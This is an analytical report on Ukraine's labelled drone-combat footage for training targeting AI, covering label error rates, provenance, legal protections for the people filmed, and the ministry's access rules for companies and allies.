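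The team put difficult cases into its validation set. For a given Russian tank, the set contains different colour schemes and examples under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting. This makes the test harder than a random selection of frames would. But difficult cases cannot correct for a labelling rule that is wrong in both the training and validation sets, because a detector that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct.

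ThePrint reported that the ministry at one time declined to give any information about Avengers. The ministry has since described the dataset's size and broad contents, but it has not published the full class list, the number of examples in each class, how many people check each frame, or an error rate. A total of 5 million could include a great many trucks and only a few hundred examples of a rare radar vehicle. The published categories are all targets, so it is unclear whether annotators mark ambulances, civilian cars or people who are not soldiers.

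The ministry has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, since counts by class would help Russia guess which of its vehicles the models recognise poorly. The case is weaker for withholding an overall error rate or a description of how review works, and the ministry could still give approved developers the full figures in private.

### How far labellers agree

One inexpensive way to check the labels is to have two people label the same objects separately and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. If almost everything in the footage is military, two labellers who almost always answered "military" without looking would agree nearly every time.

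Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose that two labellers sort 100 objects, and each calls 80 of them military:

| | Second labeller: military | Second labeller: not military |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: military** | 75 | 5 |
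| **First labeller: not military** | 5 | 15 |

The two labellers agree on 90 of the 100 objects. By chance, both would say "military" for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of objects, and "not military" for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The table shows weaker agreement on the non-military label. At least one labeller called 25 of the objects non-military, but both did so for only 15 of those.

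An archive of confirmed strikes would be even more lopsided. If two labellers each called 98 of 100 objects military and their labels matched on 98, kappa would be only 0.49. At least one of them would have called three objects non-military, but they would have agreed on only one of those. Those three objects matter far more to anyone worried about attacks on civilians than the 97 that both called military.

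Kappa can miss labelling errors. It compares class labels for objects that both people have marked, so it doesn't count a vehicle that neither noticed or measure whether a box fits. Two people can also agree because they made the same mistake, which is more likely if both started from the same machine proposal. A high kappa on machine-assisted labels is reassuring only if some of the checkers worked without seeing the proposals.

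### What experiments on label errors have found

*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of label error: a wrong class, a badly placed box, a missing box, and a box where there is no object. Recent experiments suggest that missing boxes are the most common, at least in the public datasets that researchers have relabelled.

In a 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of street images for research on self-driving cars. In 1,497 images with 896 pedestrian labels, they found 228 people whom the original annotators had missed and 156 with inaccurate boxes. The annotators had missed or inaccurately boxed between 18% and 49% of pedestrians, depending on whether the researchers counted small or doubtful figures.

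The researchers concluded that low-quality relabelling could add more errors than it removed. In the cheapest method, 11 people answered one question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred new errors. Asking first whether the object was a real human and then what the person was doing introduced fewer. The researchers counted errors against their own most careful labels, so the counts are only as reliable as those labels. When they checked the labels in a sample of 200 images, they found that they had missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians.

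In 2026 Penquitt and colleagues extended the work to four well-known datasets. Annotators placed a dot on anything that might belong to a class. They did this in three rounds, and could see the dots from earlier rounds. Two annotators then worked on the box for each dot. At least 11 people chose the object's class or answered that they could not tell, and ambiguous objects went to 11 more. The researchers compared the result with the original labels. Percentages in the table are relative to the number of original labels.

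| Dataset | Original labels | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences come from labelling rules rather than carelessness. KITTI's creators deliberately left certain regions unlabelled, and COCO's annotators sometimes put one box around a group. Most of the missing objects were small or hard to identify. When the researchers counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators largely agreed on, the share of missing boxes fell to 2.4% in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO. These lower figures are less reassuring for drone footage, where many important objects are smaller than 40 pixels.

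The new labels also changed the scores of existing detectors. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. It had been finding real objects that the original annotators had not marked. Model rankings mostly held on COCO, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first among the six models. The study describes the rankings as largely stable.

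These results partly support the view of "Walrus", the National Guard developer who considers labels far more important than the choice of model. On COCO, RT-DETR-L and YOLOv8-L scored less than one point apart under the original labels, while changing the labels lowered each score by about four or five points. But the choice of model mattered too, since the weakest of the six models scored 28 points below the best on the original labels. Because the experiment rescored detectors already trained on the original labels, it is stronger evidence about how labels affect test scores than about how much a detector would gain from training on better ones.

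Software can look for errors by comparing labels with a detector's output. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) tested this by adding errors to four agricultural datasets at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At the lowest rate, the method typically found more than 90% of missing and invented boxes. Misplaced boxes were harder to catch, and performance fell as the error rate rose.

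Real errors were much harder to find than artificial ones. In the 2026 tests by Penquitt and colleagues, the simplest method worked best, ahead of three specialised ones. It took the boxes that had no matching label and ranked them by the detector's confidence. On COCO it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Checking every unmatched box would have found 98% of the errors, but only about 2% of the boxes would have contained one. Real errors are probably harder to find because human annotators tend to miss small, half-hidden objects that detectors also miss, while artificial errors fall on easy and hard objects alike.

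None of these experiments used combat footage, so Avengers may have different error rates. Camouflage, smoke and poor radio links probably make its frames harder to label than street scenes in daylight. But its labellers may have information that crowd workers lack, such as a DELTA entry recording what a scout saw at the same place.

### What a label cannot establish

Reviewers can fix an unlabelled truck, a loose bounding box or a tank labelled as a howitzer by checking the frame again. Other mistakes require evidence from outside the frame. CSIS notes that both armies deploy inflatable tanks and false artillery, and ten reviewers may all label a convincing decoy as a real tank. Later footage or a report from the ground could correct the label.

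The same applies to labelling which side a tank belongs to. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so an annotator may know that one is Russian only from the date and location of the flight. Livingstone reports that the ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers. If anonymising removes locations, outside developers will have little way to check these labels.

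When annotators label people, the missing facts often decide whether an attack is lawful. International humanitarian law protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An annotator can see a figure lying in a field but may be unable to tell whether that person is hiding, wounded or dead. The questions in the 2025 pedestrian study stayed within these limits. Annotators could report that someone was sitting or lying down, or answer that they couldn't see, but they weren't asked why the person was lying there.

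If all 11 annotators agree that a box contains a person, the label has a probability of 1, even if none of them can tell whether the person is a civilian. Adding annotators does not solve this problem, because disagreement between them measures only doubt about what is visible.

Surrender also takes place over time, while most labels describe a single frame. In the strike video that the Washington Post described, one frame might show the soldier's raised arms and another a running man. UNITED24 Media mentions footage of soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones. In a still from such a clip, a raised arm could be part of an attempt to escape. Annotators could label whole clips and record the sequence of movements, but they would still have to infer what the person intended.

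Labelling can lose information that the camera recorded if the class list has no category for it. Human Rights Watch's *Screengrab of a drone video showing an ambulance* comes from a video that a Telegram channel affiliated with the Russian military posted in August 2024. It shows Viacheslav Khlopov and his colleagues beside their ambulance after a drone-dropped munition struck it. An annotator working from a list like ZIR's might label the vehicle as a minivan and the crew as infantry. A developer can prevent the first mistake by adding an ambulance class if the vehicle's markings are visible. To label an unmarked vehicle carrying the wounded correctly, an annotator would need information that the frame does not contain.

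Labels based on outside knowledge can also cause detection errors, even when the knowledge is correct. Suppose an annotator learns from intercepted radio traffic that a white van was carrying ammunition, and labels it a military vehicle. In the frame it looks the same as a white van delivering bread. Training on that label makes the detector more likely to mark both vans as military. It would be safer to label the object as a van and store the intelligence in a separate field.

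## Where the footage comes from and who has rights over it

The date and place of a flight can clarify details that are unclear from the video alone, such as which army a Soviet-designed tank belonged to. How much of this information a developer receives, and how much anyone can check, depends on who supplied the video.

### What a buyer can verify

A state archive is best placed to check a recording because it holds other records of the same event. Ukraine's defence ministry can compare a clip in DELTA with the unit's report, the mission log and often a second video. Once the ministry has anonymised the data, an outside developer can't repeat the comparison and has to trust that someone made it. Avengers also takes footage from closed-circuit cameras, according to The Express Tribune. The cameras' positions are known, so it's easy to tell where their footage was filmed, but they record anyone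 who walks past.

A single unit can supply original files from its own drones, sometimes with flight logs that a buyer can check against the video. If the log puts the drone over a river at noon in June, the video should show a river and short shadows. But the unit may not have the authority to hand the files over. Volunteer systems such as OCHI add an intermediary. OCHI stored the feeds that crews sent it, so a buyer would want to see both the crews' permission to OCHI and OCHI's permission to the buyer.

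Companies can also obtain footage when soldiers test their products. Under a government resolution of April 2026, the ministry can buy new equipment and give it to units to test in combat. The law firm Asters explains in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* that a trial report may include video, log files and intercepted radio data. Trial footage could therefore be unusually well documented, since several records describe the same flight. But a manufacturer has a reason to favour flights in which its product worked when it shares footage.

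Captured equipment is another source. Nordmo (2026), in *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi*, reported the launch of Trophylab, a Ukrainian service that shares information about captured Russian weapons. A developer using photographs of a captured vehicle can be nearly certain of its type, but the photographs show it parked and in plain view. A captured drone may also contain recordings. A buyer of those recordings needs to know who removed the memory card and whether the drone's clock was right.

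Video from social media is the hardest to verify. Platforms usually compress uploads and strip their metadata, so the caption may be the only description left. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026) describes a strike video that Russian military channels had celebrated as the "elimination" of enemy forces. Independent monitors found that the drone had targeted a young civilian. A developer who used captions as labels would have labeled that civilian as a combatant in the training set.

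### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record keeps the facts about a recording attached to it. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Quadcopter, thermal camera, 640 × 512 pixels | Choose footage that matches a product's camera |
| Time | 14 February 2026, 06:40, from the satellite-navigation clock | Match the clip with other reports of the same event |
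| Place | Kharkiv region; the owner holds the exact position | Compare the terrain, and ask the owner who held the ground |
| Unit | Code number; the owner holds the name | Send the crew a question about a doubtful frame |
| Edits | Cropped to remove on-screen text, compressed once | Distinguish camera faults from later changes |
| Labeller | Annotator 212, starting from a machine proposal | Find every frame that a careless annotator labelled |
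| Permitted uses | Training by Ukrainian companies until December 2027, no copying | Leave the clip out of projects that the licence does not cover |

The record has to stay attached to the right file. Archives can do this with a cryptographic hash, a function that reduces a file of any size to a short string of digits. Unlike the hashes that find near-duplicate frames, its output changes completely if a single pixel changes. The archive calculates the hash when the file arrives and signs it with a secret key. If a buyer later recalculates the hash and gets the same string, the file hasn't changed since it arrived. The match doesn't prove that the scene was real or that the crew entered the right date.

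Every edited version of a clip needs its own hash and a link to the version it came from, and every labelled frame needs the same kind of link. Suppose a developer learns that an annotator marked a civilian as infantry in a clip that supplied 40 frames. The links let the developer find all 40 and every model trained on them. Without the links, someone would have to search millions of images by eye, and nobody could say which models were trained on the clip.

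Large military drones can automatically record much of the information about when and how footage was shot. NATO's motion imagery standard, STANAG 4609, provides for embedding the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction in the video stream. A cheap strike drone may send only an analogue picture with the battery level displayed on it, so the crew has to supply the missing details.

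A full record is also dangerous to share. "Walrus", the National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that training images could contain highly sensitive information about areas of operations, tactics and targeting. Holding back the exact position, as in the table, reduces the risk, but the buyer then can't check the position without the owner's help. The value of the record therefore depends on whether the owner answers questions.

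### Describing a whole dataset

The idea of a standard description for datasets comes from civilian research. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues noted that electronic components come with a sheet of their characteristics and recommended uses, while datasets had nothing similar. They proposed questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, and how it is distributed and maintained. Some questions concern the people in the data, including whether they knew about the collection and consented to it. People shown in combat video will almost never have consented.

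*Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Afina and Grand-Clément of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes data as a severely underexplored issue in discussions of how to govern military AI. It lists the practices that need attention, from collection and labelling through transfer to archiving and deletion. Deletion deserves more attention than it usually gets, because deleting a clip from an archive doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

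In Ukraine, the nearest equivalents to a datasheet are the Avengers labelling standards and the agreements that companies sign before they train on the ministry's data. According to Asters' summary, the agreements must define where and for how long a company may use the software, how the ministry monitors compliance and whether subcontractors may take part. Together, the standards and agreements would provide much of the information in a datasheet, but the ministry has not published details of frame selection, label checks or the people filmed.

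### Who owns a recording

Ukraine's copyright law defines an author as a person whose creative activity produced a work, and an audiovisual work as a sequence of frames joined by a single creative concept. A documentary edited from drone clips would easily qualify as an audiovisual work. Unedited reconnaissance video probably would not, because the pilot was looking for vehicles rather than making a film. The pilot could argue that choosing the angles and when to zoom was still creative, and that copyright doesn't usually depend on artistic merit.

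The organisation that assembles and labels the footage may have a stronger claim. European Union law gives the maker of a database a separate right if obtaining, checking or presenting its contents took substantial investment, even when the contents involve no creativity. That right would belong to the maker of the collection, not to the crews who filmed the footage.

Ukrainian officials have been trying to clarify what soldiers own. A research note from the Ukrainian parliament analyses draft law 13110, registered in March 2025, which would change the rules on intellectual property created in connection with military service. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Inventors serving in the military will be eligible to receive rewards* says that soldiers' technical solutions have lacked the protection given to civilian inventions. Karpus (2025), in *The Ministry of Defense will award military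 inventors and protect their copyright*, describes the proposal as a way to reward inventors while the state uses their work. The proposal would do little for a pilot who films a strike unless the video counts as a creative work.

Secrecy law probably matters more than copyright. Since March 2022, Ukraine's criminal code has punished the unauthorised spread of information about where Ukrainian forces are. A unit could therefore commit an offence by giving a company recent video, even if nobody holds the copyright. The company might then have a perfect copy of footage that its supplier had no right to release.

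### The EView collection

Enabled Intelligence's Ukrainian footage is a useful test of how much a seller discloses. The Virginia company keeps its labelled data in a library called EView. In June 2026 its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the new footage was EView's first full-motion video from Ukraine. Its labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. Kant described the footage as validated and ready for training.

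He did not say where the video came from. Ukrainska Pravda's report relied on the same interview and quoted no Ukrainian official. A crew that filmed eight hours every day would need 171 years to record the collection's 500,000 hours, and a hundred such crews would need about 21 months. The footage must therefore have come from many units, or from someone who had already gathered their recordings.

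Kant's account also doesn't mention a licence or a Ukrainian authority that approved the release. The footage seems unlikely to have come through the ministry's training programme. According to Asters, the programme's rules forbid extracting or copying the content, and a company can hardly label video and add it to a library without copying it. The footage may have come through a separate agreement with the ministry, or through a deal with units, a volunteer group or drone makers. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened, or that anyone acted improperly.

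The footage is also described as "labelled", but software almost certainly produced most of the labels, unless many of them describe whole clips. Drawing just one box in one frame per minute of footage would mean 30 million boxes. At the 44 seconds per box that Penquitt and colleagues measured for pedestrians, this would take about 367,000 hours, or more than 180 years of full-time work for one person. A buyer should ask how many of the labels a person has checked.

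Kant said the collection was available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, but did not explain who approves them or on what grounds. Users need not be armed forces, since he mentioned parcel delivery and remote sensing as likely commercial uses. Two years earlier, in ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence and SkyFi Partner to Transform Military and IC Missions* (2024), he said government and commercial customers could easily reach the EView library through the portal of SkyFi, a satellite-imagery company. It is unclear whether the Ukrainian video is available there or whether buyers of combat footage face stricter checks.

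Enabled Intelligence may have good reasons for its silence. Naming the units could endanger them, and the company may show its government customers a full record in private. A buyer could test such a record by picking 200 clips at random. If the seller can trace every one to a crew and a signed release, the buyer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of all the clips lack a proper record. If the clips are of similar length, a collection of this size could still include up to 7,500 hours of video of unknown origin.

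### How altered video enters the data

A developer who collects video from social media will also collect fakes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) examined Russian videos that purported to show soldiers raising flags in captured settlements. Between 1 June and 30 August, the institute counted at least 35 that it suspected were altered with AI. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of these as altered, with high confidence.

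The makers of these videos apparently start with real footage of a village near the front. They use a generative model to insert soldiers and a flag, then cut the result together with authentic scenes. Quick pans and zooms keep the fake figures on screen only briefly, but some errors are still visible. One soldier had impossible proportions and suddenly vanished, and in another video a flag melted into a roof.

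Geolocation, the standard check on war footage, doesn't catch this because the village is real, so an analyst can correctly match the buildings and roads in the video to satellite images. Limiting a collection to official accounts wouldn't solve the problem either, since the Telegram channel of Russia's 3rd Combined Arms Army posted at least two of the suspected videos. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the practice to several bloggers and some units, and sees no sign of central direction. It suggests that certain units wanted to convince their own commanders that they had met deadlines.

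That motive matters for military archives as well as for scraped data, because it gives a unit a reason to send a false recording up its own chain of command. If nobody checks units' recordings before they enter the archive that Russia's defence ministry has opened to developers, even official footage could show soldiers who were never there.

Detection software offers limited help. If all 35 suspected videos were altered, the software confidently flagged 29% of them. The analysts note that these tools sometimes miss changes that a trained observer can plainly see.

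The damage to a large training set would probably be small. If each of the 35 videos lasted 20 seconds and a developer kept one frame a second, they would contribute 700 frames, or 0.07% of a million-frame collection. The same 700 frames would matter a great deal in a test set of 2,000, particularly if they were the only pictures of soldiers standing in the open. Reposts add to the number, since each copy is compressed differently and has a different cryptographic hash, so a check for identical hashes would not catch it. Unlike data poisoning, all this can happen without anyone intending to harm a model.

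### What the law gives the people filmed

The Geneva Conventions protect people in combat footage according to their situation. They give a soldier who is still fighting no right to avoid being filmed. Once he is a prisoner, Article 13 of the Third Convention requires his captors to protect him from insults and "public curiosity". In its 2020 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as prohibiting the release of images that identify a prisoner, with narrow exceptions.

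Soldiers who surrender to a drone do not fit clearly into any of these positions. They may follow the drone for a kilometre before meeting a human captor, and lawyers could disagree about when their protection against public curiosity begins.

Article 27 of the Fourth Convention protects civilians in similar words, but only those in the hands of a state of which they are not nationals. It covers a Ukrainian civilian whom Russian forces film in an occupied town, but not one whom a Ukrainian drone films in Ukrainian-held territory. The parties to a conflict must also prevent the despoiling of the dead, and the First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions, requires respect for their remains. Under the rules of the International Criminal Court, the dead can be victims of the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity.

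These rules contain no provision on training data, and the phrase "public curiosity" fits it poorly, since a few engineers working with footage on a closed military platform are hardly the public. A commercial library with undisclosed customers is a harder case. Using a prisoner's identifiable face in a company's advertising would raise much the same objection as showing it on television.

Data-protection law can cover combat footage, because video of an identifiable person is personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has an article that lets states restrict people's rights for the sake of defence. Afina and Grand-Clément fairly stress that each restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out a blanket exemption under that article. But another article excludes activities outside EU law from the regulation altogether, and the preamble gives national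 security as an example. A defence ministry that trains its own model may therefore not have to show that its restrictions are proportionate.

A private company has less room than a state to avoid data-protection rules. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that telecommunications firms remain bound by these rules even when a state orders them to retain data for national security. By similar reasoning, a European drone maker that trains models on footage of identifiable people may have to comply. The EU's data-protection regulation does not cover the dead. Ukraine is outside the EU and has its own data-protection law, which also allows restrictions for national security. Guidance from Ukraine's human rights ombudsman explains how the public can avoid violating privacy when filming with drones, but it offers no comparable protection from military drone cameras.

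Whether a person is identifiable depends partly on distance. From 100 metres away, a high-definition camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip about 115 metres across, so a face 15 centimetres wide takes up two or three pixels. At five metres it takes up about 50, enough for a friend to recognise. The last second of a strike video is therefore far more revealing than most of the flight, though a zoom lens can produce the same detail from much farther away. Relatives may also recognise someone by his clothes, his car or the place where he died.

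### Blurring, deleting and keeping the originals

The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reported ethical concerns about training AI on battlefield video, along with the ministry's response that it needs better targeting to compete with Russia. Military need is a stronger reason to train on the footage than to keep every face visible, because facial features are of little use in detecting people from 100 metres away.

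Blurring faces seems to reduce recognition accuracy only slightly. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a large collection of everyday photographs and found that accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. This result may not hold for combat footage. If annotators blur only the people in a frame, a detector may learn to detect the blur. Blurring whole bodies would be worse, since it could hide raised hands, a wound or a medic's armband, which show that a person may be protected from attack.

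Deletion has a similar drawback. Removing every clip of a civilian would spare those people further exposure, but it would also leave the detector with no examples of the people it most needs to distinguish from soldiers. Restricting access avoids this, because approved developers could train on clips of civilians or prisoners inside a closed system where nobody could browse or export them. Even with restricted access or blurring, the people filmed would still have helped to build a weapon without being asked, and anyone who considers that the main wrong will accept only leaving them out of the dataset.

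The strongest practical reason not to delete footage is that it may be evidence of a crime. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Its evidence included videos that the attackers' side had published. The clip that Bellini reported seemed to be only a boast until monitors looked closely at the person in it. A 2024 practical guide from a legal institute of Ukraine's Security Service is devoted to the use of drones in criminal investigations.

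Civilians also record attacks and have built evidence libraries online, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine* describes. In November 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, opened a more formal archive to journalists and investigators on request (EBU, 2025). It holds more than 30,000 reports and verified material from social media. Each item has at least one of 100 tags for human rights violations, according to Advanced Television's *EBU to open digital Ukraine Archive* (2025), and users can search by category of war crime. A clip of a drone hitting a civilian van could appear there as a possible crime and in a training set as a successful vehicle detection.

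Investigators need the original file. The Berkeley Protocol, a 2020 guide to online investigations from the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, recommends preserving digital material unaltered and recording everyone who has handled it. A cropped and blurred training copy does not meet that standard. An archive can serve both investigators and developers by sealing the original and giving developers an edited copy that links back to it. This requires extra storage and staff time, but very little compared with labelling.

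The harder problem is deciding who should keep the proof that a video has not been altered. The armed force whose pilot fired usually holds the original, and it has the most to lose if the video shows a crime. Soldiers may also never upload such a clip. For recordings that do reach the archive, the ministry could send each day's cryptographic hashes to an outside body, such as a court registry. The hashes would not reveal what the videos show, but if a file later disappeared or changed, its hash would prove that the original had existed.

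## How companies and allies are given access

Under the access rules that Ukraine's government adopted in 2026, companies and allied armed forces train their models inside the defence ministry's platform and take away only the trained models. The published rules explain in some detail who may get access, but contain very little about what developers may do with the models afterwards.

### From separate deals to standing rules

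Before 2026 the ministry guarded the data closely. At one time it would not describe the Avengers dataset, and outsiders obtained combat data through separate deals. In June 2025, for example, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, agreed to share battlefield technology. Defence Industry Europe's *UK and Ukraine sign defence technology agreement to boost drone production* described data from the front going directly into British production lines.

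Early in 2026, the government opened Brave1 Dataroom, the first standing arrangement to give companies access. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, its founders were the defence and digital ministries, the armed forces, a research institute of military intelligence and Palantir. They began with detecting and intercepting enemy drones, because Russia's mass attacks had made it urgent for interceptors to find targets on their own.

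On 12 March the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which opened the ministry's main collection to companies and foreign partners. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko presented it as an experimental project. The resolution came as armed forces around the world were starting to use systems that guide a drone to its target without a pilot, as Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) noted.

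The offer took months to put into practice. In June the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* described Avengers Labs as a platform where Ukrainian and international companies could already train models, but the ministry reported the first signed licences only in August. According to the June statement, the government is in a hurry because it wants every drone at the front to have computer vision, and it expects foreign help to speed this up. Fedorov, the minister who launched the policy, had left the post by late August, but the policy continued, and a later minister, Evgeniy Khmara, announced Denmark's entry in November.

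### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

The two Ukrainian platforms work on the same principle but hold different data, and different organisations run them.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, above all Shahed drones | Labelled frames of ground and aerial targets, mostly from DELTA |
| Operator | Brave1 | The defence ministry's innovation centre, which also builds DELTA |
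| Software | Palantir | The ministry's innovation centre |
| Users | Ukrainian companies, more than 130 by November 2026 | Ukrainian companies since August 2026, then Britain and Denmark |
| Main use | Interceptor drones | Target detection and drone guidance |

The Dataroom specialises in the pictures that interceptor companies need, which show small, fast objects against the sky in different weather and through different sensors. Companies that want to find howitzers under trees need Avengers Labs instead.

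By November the Dataroom's users had developed more than 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026), in the Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. That is about eight per company. Developers usually train many versions of a model before they keep one, so the total may include many discarded versions, and it doesn't show how many models run on drones.

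Palantir supplied the software on which the Dataroom runs. In its two statements about the Dataroom, the ministry does not give the company ownership of the data or permission to train on it. The arrangement still creates some dependence, because once more than 130 companies have fitted their work to Palantir's tools, a dispute over price, maintenance or American export policy would disrupt all of them.

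Ukraine may be reducing that dependence. In November Brave1 announced that the two platforms would merge, with Avengers Labs as the main environment for training and testing, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). The merger is meant to bring in more international partners under agreements between governments, so allied developers may gain access to aerial data that only Ukrainian companies could use before. The account in Компьютерное Обозрение does not mention Palantir, and it is unclear whether the merged platform will keep Palantir's software.

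### From the application to the trained model

Asters' summary of Resolution 310 and the ministry's own instructions show most of the route that a Ukrainian company has to follow.

The company must first belong to an eligible group. According to Asters, these groups are suppliers to the ministry's procurement service, contractors on state defence orders, enterprises that the state recognises as critical to the armed forces, and firms on an electronic register of bidders and contractors. The company sends the ministry a free-form letter with details of itself and its chief executive, proof that it qualifies, and confirmation that it is under no sanctions and has no links with Russia. Companies have been able to apply through a website since August.

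Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has 30 days to review a company's application. It checks the owners, beneficial owners and managers for Russian ties. Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately control a firm or profit from it, so this check should cover an investor who hides behind a holding company in a third country, if the ministry can trace them. The company must not own a business in Russia, be under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or have premises or operations in occupied territory.

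If the company passes, the ministry offers it an agreement that works as a licence. The agreement must cover the territory and period of use, confidentiality, liability for breaches and how the two sides settle disputes. It must also state whether the company pays, though Ukrainian companies do not. The licence is non-exclusive, so the ministry can grant the same rights to a competitor.

Developers train models inside the platform, where they can also fine-tune an existing model or measure how well a finished one performs. The resolution forbids direct access that would let anyone extract, copy or pass on the frames. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether developers may view individual frames on a screen. This matters because a developer whose detector keeps marking tractors as tanks would normally start by looking at the images it got wrong. If the platform returns only scores,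 the developer may have to guess what is causing the errors.

The last step is to take the model out as a file of weights, which is tiny compared with the data. A detector with 25 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 50 megabytes. Five million frames at half a megabyte each would take up 2.5 terabytes, or 50,000 times as much. The ministry can therefore hand over the model and keep the video, but because the file is so small, anyone who holds the model can copy it in seconds.

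The resolution classifies AI models developed in the project as military-purpose goods, which the ministry may export with a permit from the State Export Control Service. Asters describes the permit for exports by the ministry itself. It is less clear how the rules apply when a foreign partner trains its own model on the platform and downloads the weights in its own country.

### How foreign users get in

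The resolution lets the ministry give other states' defence authorities access to its software under a treaty or a special access agreement. It excludes the aggressor state, states with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones, and states under European Union restrictions on arms transfers. The last exclusion is the closest to a test of how a government uses force, since the EU often imposes arms embargoes in response to repression or war, but it would not exclude a government that has a poor record and is not under an embargo.

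Foreign companies have gained access through their own defence ministries. The British ministry invites proposals from British firms. In Denmark, the armed forces' AI centre signed the access agreement and may bring in companies and research institutions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). It isn't clear whether Ukraine repeats its ownership checks on each of these firms or trusts the allied ministry to have made them. If it relies on the ally, a weak check there could give an unsuitable firm access to Ukraine's archive.

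### What the published terms leave open

The terms that Asters lists concern access to the ministry's software and data. Few of them clearly follow the model into use.

The published terms set no limit on what a model may do. Two of the main scenarios the ministry gives for models trained on Avengers data are terminal guidance and a mode in which people send the machine to an area, where it finds a target by itself and acts on its "mission logic". A company that meets the other conditions can therefore use the platform to build a weapon that chooses its own target. The ministry may set further limits in individual licences.

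The rules also barely cover resale. A licence has to name the territory where the company may use the software, and the ministry could word that clause to cover the trained model too. But the published criteria apply to applicants. If a Ukrainian startup is approved, trains a detector for its drones and later sells itself to a foreign group, the criteria don't require a check on the new owner. They also don't require companies to report the sale of a model or delete the weights when the licence expires. General export law may cover some of these cases, particularly if the model crosses the border inside a drone.

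Every agreement must include a procedure for monitoring whether the company keeps to the access conditions. That would let the ministry act against a firm that lent its login to someone else. Asters mentions no duty, however, to test the finished model before it leaves the platform, for example by measuring how often it marks an ambulance as a military truck. The routes into the platform also do not obviously include outside auditors. A human-rights organisation is neither a military supplier nor a foreign defence authority, so it would need an invitation from one of these.

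Some of this vagueness is understandable in an experimental wartime project. The government wanted companies on the platform quickly, and a long list of duties would have slowed them down. It can easily add conditions to each new licence, but imposing them on models that have already left the platform would be much harder.

### Why Britain counts as the first partner

Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026, four months before the British agreement. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes Fedorov's promise that partners would gain "unique battlefield data from DELTA and other digital systems". Yet the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes Britain as the first international partner set to gain access to Avengers Labs.

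Both statements can be true. The German announcement concerned data, and it came before the ministry had reported any licence for Avengers Labs. Livingstone explains that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had never given a foreign country access to the machine-learning infrastructure behind its own models. In September, the Ukrainian ministry made the narrower claim that Britain was the first partner whose defence companies would have access to the platform, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* (2026). DroneXL (2026) more loosely called Britain the first to sign for the full archive.

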